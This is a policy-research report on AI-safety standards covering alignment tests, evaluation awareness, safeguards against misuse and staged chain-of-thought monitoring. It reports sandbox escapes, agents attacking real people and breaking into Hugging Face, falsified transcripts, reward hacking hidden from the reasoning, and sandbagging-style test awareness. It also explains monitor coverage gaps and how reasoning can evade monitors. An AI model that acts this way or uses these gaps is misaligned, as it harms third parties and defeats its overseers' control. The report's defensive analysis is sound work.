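Anthropic uses a wider range of tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card, the developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Anthropic's latest model. Besides an automated audit, the alignment assessment covers reward hacking during training, behaviour on impossible tasks and during pilot use, honesty, and attempts to leave a sandbox. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

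Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

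This test suits a standard better than a general score for good behaviour does, because it counts a specific act. An outside tester could run the same scenarios on another lab's model, as long as the scenarios stayed secret. But the fall from 39% to 3.1% does not show which training change caused it, or whether the newer model had detected that it was being tested.

Mythos 5 also shows that a favourable overall rating may give little indication of how serious the consequences of a model's behaviour could be. At its release, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In July 2026, it showed this tendency during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations by attempting to attack real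 people who had nothing to do with the test.

### Why evaluation awareness weakens the tests

Evaluation awareness makes good test results hard to trust, and it is now very common in some tests. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

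The 96% figure counts how often Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, whether or not this changed what the model did. Anthropic also has a narrower measure, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews each audit session using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence an important choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of sessions scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

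peralice tried to measure this directly for one tempting task, by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the older Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57% to 53%. If the effect is typical, a lab that tested Fable 5.2 in an obvious benchmark would have concluded that it cheated about a fifth as often as it did without the sentence. It is only one task, though, and peralice deliberately picked a sentence that earlier work suggested would be revealing.

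OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A correct description and a false one moved them in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also had the largest gaps. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

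These two results are compatible, since the sentence peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together they mean that a fixed adjustment, such as doubling every measured rate of misbehaviour, can't correct for evaluation awareness, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and on what it infers the test is about.

A model's behaviour can be harmful even when it believes that a situation is unreal. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original evaluation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues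 recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

Bad behaviour is worrying even when a model suspects it is being tested, but good behaviour may just mean that the model recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If two expert teams cannot settle this for one well-studied incident, an inspector applying a pass mark has little chance of determining why a model passed.

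Testers can reduce the problem. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in UK AISI's version of Petri than in the original. To test its realism, the institute ran summaries of tasks its staff had given to a coding agent through the test environment, then checked whether models could tell the resulting sessions from real ones. Using real tasks helps separate suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by an odd task. The 96% figure came from a later model, so testers probably have to keep improving their environments as models get better at recognising tests.

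Besides a good score, a standard could therefore require labs to run part of each test with and without hints that it is a test, publish the difference in results, and compare the results with records of real use. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, so at least one lab considers that comparison practical.

### Teams of agents

Alignment training and testing usually involve one model working alone, but companies increasingly split a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) used five Anthropic models to study whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a team.

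In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both on the 100 test patients, because 28 had sepsis and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

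With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two least capable models. But when the task was to build a news recommender without too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on another.

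Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies. They had agents review one another's work, gave the reviewers instructions about safety, added a group chat, and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. None consistently brought the team back to the level of a single agent, although the group chat helped somewhat with the most capable models on the sepsis task.

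Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though not equally well for every model. The most reliable approach was to have a safety lead and also have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. With this approach, teams matched a single agent on the sepsis task for all five models. On the news recommender, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

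The main explanation appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The researchers had another model read the records of each sepsis run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but only 6% of the benefit of the safety specification, which seems to work by making each agent more cautious. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news recommender.

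The researchers also tried the approach on ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, appointing an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of the team's proposals above the single agent's. This suggests the benefit extends beyond programming.

A rule that every team must have a safety lead would be easy to follow and check, since an inspector could read the team's settings. It would not guarantee safety, because the researchers aimed only for the team to match a single agent, which might itself be unsafe. The agents also shared a goal and had no reason to work against one another, so the study provides little evidence about teams in which one agent is trying to cause harm.

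### Why the evidence on misuse is stronger

The evidence for safeguards against misuse is closer to what a standard needs. Some labs run classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In real use, the model refused an extra 0.38% of requests and took 23.7% more computing to run.

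Those numbers cover how much the safeguard catches, how many extra refusals it causes and what it costs. If nearly all requests are harmless, refusing an extra 0.38% means about 3,800 unnecessary refusals per million requests. A drafter could set a limit for each number, and an outside tester could check whether the safeguard meets it.

Protection against misuse is easier to measure because testers can attack a safeguard and know when they have succeeded, and there is usually no reason for a classifier to behave better during a test. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that UK AISI's experts once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. An inspector could use the same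 measure on any lab's model but would have to allow for the testers' skill. Every system that UK AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model specially written text to circumvent its safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed. If a rule set a maximum success rate without specifying the number of tries, a lab could easily meet it by testing only a few.

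The Frontier Model Forum's doubts about unlearning seem justified, since Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. They found that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data protects models with published weights more robustly. Filtering would therefore be a better requirement than unlearning for labs that publish weights, though it is hard to be sure a filter has removed everything dangerous from such a large body of text.

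### Which results hold across labs

The most widely supported finding is that models recognise tests, which weakens the evidence from those tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have all reported it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research by Neo Research showing that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could tell when they were being evaluated.

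Researchers have also replicated the finding that reward hacking can spread into other misbehaviour. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found this in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's open Qwen models after training them on examples of harmless cheating. The evidence for the remedies is narrower, since the 75–90% reduction from inoculation prompting comes from Anthropic's study of its own models.

Apollo Research's involvement strengthens the finding of a thirtyfold reduction in covert behaviour, but both models in the study were OpenAI's. The results for teams come only from Anthropic's models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The weakened-sandbox rates are Anthropic's own measurements. UK AISI's sabotage tests and jailbreak measurements are independent and cover more than one company, so standard-setters could adopt those methods with more confidence than they could require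 any particular way of training a model.

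## What does live chain-of-thought monitoring involve, and what does it catch?

Training and testing don't remove all misbehaviour, so labs also monitor a model's reasoning and actions while it works. An inspector can test a live monitor by planting violations, much as testers attack safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes one such system. In July, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the level of hacking skill that its framework calls "Critical".

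### From the first signal to a pause

The system works in stages, starting with the check that takes the least computation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. OpenAI runs small detectors on these activations at every token. The detectors add little work because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and they don't have to wait for the model to finish a sentence. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the inside of models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and detectors that can pick it up in real time.

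When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the case advances. They examine what the model did with its tools, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) divides this automated work into four layers, and people respond after the last one.

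"Chain-of-thought monitoring" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the August design. Its first stage does not read any text, and the investigators receive only what that stage passes on. If the detectors miss a violation, the investigators won't receive it, even if the model wrote down its plan plainly.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the agent's work.

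Even when everyone meets both targets, up to an hour can pass between the first signal and the pause, and people can take longer than planned. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

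OpenAI has since made stopping a model much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to every research job that runs a model, that halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down. Making the decision is now by far the slowest step, and OpenAI no longer requires one for some events. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stopping works for an event that is easy to define, but a person still has to judge whether an odd-looking command was an attack or a clumsy repair.

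### What the system covers and what it costs

In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model was at least as capable as Sol, which is less powerful than Astra. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have critical hacking skills. It then extended the requirement to all inference (running a model to produce output) with tools on Astra, including when staff used it for ordinary work.

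OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on reinforcement learning for its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored all the other training runs and inference in which models used tools, and the July break-in came from that unmonitored part. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, stresses that the monitoring did not fail in July, because it was not running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise examines safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of the incident.

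OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a new incident, because OpenAI is judging its own system on one it had already studied closely. The gap in coverage is a separate problem, since a monitor catches nothing while it is switched off.

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI just before the August changes. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of work from 21 July, with access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen staff. A main aim was to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that the researchers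 found between 75% and 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of activity from Codex, its coding agent.

METR estimated that about 10% of the Codex activity eligible for monitoring was not monitored from May to July because of a fault, which OpenAI fixed during the review. All these figures describe the older system, since Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the changes then in progress.

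A monitor's coverage limits what it can catch. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the violations in the activity it covers. It catches about 85% of all violations if it covers 94% of activity, and about 68% if it covers 75%. This assumes that violations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. An agent that wanted to avoid attention would presumably prefer unmonitored activity, so the monitor would catch a smaller share.

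Constantin reports that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning when the outside review began, but OpenAI says it had been paying particular attention to frontier reinforcement learning runs. They may be describing different systems, since the reviewers were looking at the monitor for internal agents. An inspector who asked only whether the lab monitors training could therefore get either answer.

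OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If monitored work made up 40% of a lab's computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the overhead and has not disclosed what share of its computing the system covers, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead.

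Monitoring in stages reduces the computing needed. If an investigation takes ten times as much computing as the session it examines, investigating every session would add 1,000% to the computing used, while investigating only the most suspicious 1% would add 10%. A smaller lab could spend less by investigating fewer cases, but it would also catch less. This is a good reason for a standard to set a level of performance and let each lab decide how much to spend.

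Reading the records only after something has gone wrong is also expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI credits to analyse the Hugging Face incident. It had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

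A monitor can check an action before or after the computer carries it out. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each check. If each check takes two seconds and a session contains 1,000 actions, the agent spends about 33 minutes waiting.

False alarms add up faster when the rate applies to each action rather than each session. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per action would needlessly interrupt about 63% of harmless sessions of about 1,000 actions at least once. A monitor with the same rate per session would interrupt only 0.1% of them. A lab could describe either monitor as having a "0.1% false-alarm rate", so a standard has to specify whether the rate is per action or per session.

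Checking actions one at a time can also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look acceptable. OpenAI ran into this problem with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. The model could work for hours or days, and checks on individual actions were no longer enough to track its overall goal. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

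OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew about these problems when it built the monitor. Leaving the decision to the user is also a weak point, because the user wants the task finished. For the most serious alerts, the August system also involves the safety and security teams.

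Later review is good enough when the lab can undo the damage, such as by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but not for a stolen file or an attack on another company. A reasonable rule would therefore require a check beforehand for the few kinds of action that nobody can reverse, and allow later review for the rest. Faster monitors would make it practical to check more actions in advance, a point SecurityBrief New Zealand made about an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed coding agents' sessions after the fact.

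### Monitoring in training and in use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training and monitoring of internal deployment as separate topics, and a standard probably should too.

If an agent breaks a rule during training and earns a reward for it, later versions of the model become more likely to do the same. The lab then has to stop the agent and find out whether the reward counted towards training, and it may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. A monitor that performed well in the first week of a run may also do worse in the sixth, because the model has changed.

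In ordinary use, the model stays the same, but the tasks vary much more than in training and the agent may have access to real code, messages and data. The person who assigned the task can usually say what they asked for, which helps settle whether an action was a violation. No one can do this during a training run, where the tasks come from a collection and the agents may make thousands of attempts at once.

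### How much the written reasoning adds

A lab could monitor only a model's actions, which would be simpler and would not depend on the model writing out its reasoning. The main evidence against doing so comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study OpenAI released in December 2025 that used three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers changed something about a task and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's behaviour. The second tested whether the monitor could work out how the model had reached its result, and the third tested whether it could detect a particular property of the result, such as cheating.

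In practical settings, monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions. Most frontier models in the study were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor than shorter reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it had more computing power, and that the extra power helped more if the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. A lab may therefore not need its best model as a monitor. It could also deploy a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model could be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power in total. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its answers also improved detection.

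Access to an agent's reasoning helps a monitor most when the evidence of a violation appears there and not in the agent's actions. A monitor can see a command that deletes a database without reading the reasoning, but if the agent deliberately writes a program with a subtle flaw, the flaw may look like an honest mistake and the reasoning may contain the only clue. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in simulated work. Access to the reasoning improved detection when the agent openly mentioned its hidden task there and its tool use didn't reveal it. The study still relied mainly on actions, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the agent is really doing.

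*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar result in models that run the same internal layers several times, which lets them do more of their thinking without writing it down. Monitors that saw only the model's final output did much worse than those that read the reasoning. In several examples from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model, more loops led to a shorter final answer that no longer explained how a hint in the question had influenced it, although the reasoning still did. These examples were chosen as illustrations, and the paper does not present them as evidence of deliberate concealment. The findings also may not apply to a frontier agent with access to a company's computers, because they come from a small model answering questions.

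Reading the reasoning helped in all of these studies, but the results don't justify a general figure such as "reading the reasoning doubles recall". A standard could require each lab to test its monitor on its own models with and without the reasoning, and report both results. A shrinking difference between the two would also give early warning that the reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI, cautioned that this usefulness may be fragile.

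There is less evidence from real use. By March 2026, the earlier OpenAI system had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 of them triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the monitor, and that no real session triggered the highest level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team could easily review, and at most about one per 20,000 sessions if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million.

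The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, and some that they had not. Its recall is still unknown, because nobody knows how many violations both it and the employees missed. Employees report only what they notice, and those violations are probably easier for a monitor to detect too. The absence of top-level alerts is also inconclusive, since it could mean that no serious scheming took place or that the monitor missed it.

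### Why the false alarms need a second stage

A false-alarm rate well below the 1% in the invented technique rule can still overwhelm reviewers at a busy enough lab. Suppose a lab runs a million sessions a day and ten of them contain a serious violation. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches nine of the ten and flags about 1,000 harmless sessions. If every alarm paged the staff, they would get a page about every 86 seconds.

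If a second stage re-examines every flagged session and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, an average of 8.55 real violations and ten false alarms remain. Staff then get about 19 alerts a day, one every 78 minutes, and nearly half are real.

Adding the second stage lowers recall slightly. The first stage catches 90% of violations and the second catches 95% of those, so together they catch 85.5%. Over a 30-day month, the lab misses about 44 violations, compared with 30 if it used the first stage alone. It can recover this loss by making the first stage more sensitive. If the first stage caught 98% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the second stage would have ten times as many sessions to examine, but the whole system would catch more violations than the original monitor did. The table assumes that a person needs 15 minutes for each alert.

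| Design | Violations caught per day | False alarms per day | Alerts per real violation | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9.0 | 1,000 | 112 | 252 |
| Two stages | 8.6 | 10 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Two stages, more sensitive first stage | 9.3 | 100 | 12 | 27 |

With a single stage, the lab would need more than 30 people reviewing alerts for eight hours a day. People doing such work tend to start dismissing alerts without looking properly, so the whole system's recall could fall well below 90% even if the software performed as specified.

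These numbers are invented, and they depend heavily on how common violations are. With one violation a day instead of ten, the ordinary two-stage system would produce about 13 alerts for each real violation. The 95% may also be optimistic, because a lab measures it on the cases it has, which are mostly known kinds of misbehaviour. A new kind might get past both stages for the same reason.

### What a checkable rule has to specify

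Apollo Research has proposed that independent evaluators work inside a lab and test specific claims about its monitoring, and it has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list six such claims. Among them are that monitors run wherever the lab uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the lab has good reason to trust them. To turn claims like these into a rule, a drafter would have to settle at least the following:

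- Scope, meaning which models and which kinds of work need a monitor. OpenAI's August rule is a usable starting point because it names training, evaluations and the use of tools. "Of Sol capability or higher" would need replacing with a measure that applies to other labs' models.
- Coverage, meaning the share of that work which the monitor actually examines. The lab should count from its records of everything its models ran, and treat a session as unmonitored if the monitor skipped part of it. The work of Rein and Kaufman suggests that two outsiders with enough access can produce at least a rough estimate in three weeks.
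- Recall on planted test cases, together with the false-alarm rate on ordinary work. Both should apply to the system as a whole, since in the example above the first stage would pass a 90% requirement and the two stages together would fail it. OpenAI's August post gives neither figure. OpenAI does test its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and a standard could build on that practice. An outsider should choose some of the cases, especially where the lab has built the monitor from one of its own models, because the two might share a blind spot.
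- Time to alert, counted from the violation itself. OpenAI's 30 minutes begin when the system surfaces the activity, so a monitor that took a day to notice something could still meet the target.
- Duty to respond, meaning who receives the alert, how long they have, and what happens if they are unsure or asleep. Any drill should run until the work has actually stopped. In the case that Rein describes, a test that ended with the alert would have missed the longest delay.
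- Record keeping, meaning that the lab stores the reasoning, the actions, the alerts and the staff's decisions for a fixed period, somewhere the agents cannot change them. Rein argues that labs should protect the systems that record and display this material as carefully as their other critical security systems. Henry gives a reason, citing METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

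## How long can a standard rely on chain-of-thought monitoring?

A rule that requires labs to monitor a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning is informative. It usually is now, partly because of how developers build and train models, but those methods are changing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, explains why the reasoning reveals so much and how labs could lose that information.

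### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, neural networks that process each token through a fixed series of layers. Within one token, information moves only forwards, so an early layer can't use a result that a late layer has just computed. The model can get that result back to the early layers only by outputting it as text and processing that text as input, so the chain of thought serves as its working memory.

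Suppose a model has 100 layers that can each carry out one step of reasoning. It would need at least 100 tokens of text to solve a problem that takes 10,000 steps in sequence, but it could solve an 80-step problem without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model must write out some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. They expect people to be able to read this text by default, because models learn from human language and tend to use words as humans do.

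Models also write out reasoning that they could manage without. Many examples of monitors catching misbehaviour may depend on this habit, including cases where a model wrote "Let's hack" before cheating. The habit is less reliable for monitoring than reasoning a model has to write out, because a model could drop it without losing any ability. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success so far comes from habit and how much from necessity.

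Even on a hard task, the chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. An agent may also be able to cause some serious harms with little reasoning. An agent that already has permission to delete a company's records doesn't need a long plan to do it, and companies are giving agents more such permissions.

### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, developers reward only the result, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. If they also penalise suspicious reasoning, the model can improve its score either by behaving better or by writing less about behaving badly.

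In a 2025 study of reward hacking, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to keep cheating without stating the intention. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on chain-of-thought monitorability cites the study to support its warning that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models through their reasoning.

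A lab could also run into this problem by accident. In an invented example, a lab penalizes a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discusses far fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it doesn't mention rises from 10% to 35%.

After the penalty, a monitor that relied on the reasoning alone could catch at most 65% of the shortcuts, compared with 90% before it. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would miss this decline and make the penalty seem to work well. A rule against deliberately penalising reasoning would not stop labs from penalising it by mistake, so a standard would also need to make them check what their reward systems score.

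Training can affect a model's reasoning even when developers score only its answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may change its reasoning too. If raters can see the reasoning, it may also influence how they score the answers.

Repairing flawed training tasks can have a similar effect. If a lab finds the flaws by reading models' reasoning, it will fix the tasks on which models openly plan to cheat and miss those on which they cheat without mentioning it. Over many training runs, this could favour models that don't mention their cheating. Labs should still repair the tasks, but it would help to find some of the flaws in other ways, such as inspecting the tasks directly.

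Publishing a model's reasoning is risky because the company would then want that reasoning to look respectable. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure for this reason, and Korbak and colleagues take no position on it. A standard could avoid the problem by giving auditors confidential access to the reasoning.

### Reasoning that needs no text

Models can also become harder to monitor simply because they become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how each stage of development affects how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes.

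Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without text when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and pretraining largely aims to lower it. Some changes to a model's design also improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

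The link with perplexity is hard to address in a standard because a lab can stop penalising reasoning without losing much, but it can hardly stop improving its pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that all frontier labs should at least publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the tasks their models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done so. If several labs published this information, a standard-setter might be able to predict from a base model's perplexity how much the finished model will be able to do without written reasoning.

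UK AISI measured the change using mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its reasoning, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and mathematics may be a poor guide to other kinds of reasoning. An attack that takes an expert several days would presumably still need a lot of written reasoning. But deciding to cut a corner, or to do safety research slightly badly, may take much less thought than a 40-minute competition problem.

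### Designs that reason outside language

A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. If the 100-layer model ran its layers four times, it could carry out 400 steps per token and would need only 25 tokens for the 10,000-step problem. Other experimental designs let a model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Such a model might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

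This concern became much more immediate in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design for Astra. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' impression that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. In the post *Red Alert* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line and warned that the new technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

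OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped to write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* the year before. According to Constantin, he has warned against a race into unmonitorability, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026) he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI still released a model whose reasoning it reported to be significantly less monitorable, so awareness of the problem is evidently not enough to make a lab avoid it. Google likewise acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, as 凤凰网 reports.

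### Models that can shape what they write

Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning contains, such as leaving out a certain subject. A model with little control would struggle to hide a plan it had to work out in text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little of this ability and presented the result as reassuring.

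By December, that reassurance was weaker. UK AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning, according to 凤凰网, although they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The models had been explicitly instructed to omit the content, and UK AISI gave no figure for how often they do so without being told to. But OpenAI has seen something close to that in its agents, which wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had information that they were being monitored.

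It is less clear how much harder a model becomes to monitor as it gains control over its reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to adopt requested personas in its reasoning also made it better at following reasoning instructions it had not practised, such as avoiding certain words. As the title indicates, such control can make reasoning less revealing even in a model that was not trained to evade a monitor. As in UK AISI's tests, the model's control weakened as its reasoning grew longer.

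*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives reason to separate the kinds of control a model has over its reasoning. Across twelve models, those better at adding requested content to their reasoning or changing its style were mostly easier to monitor, but the ability to leave content out was sometimes associated with being harder to monitor. A single controllability score would combine these abilities, so a lab could report a reassuring average for a model that had become very good at leaving content out.

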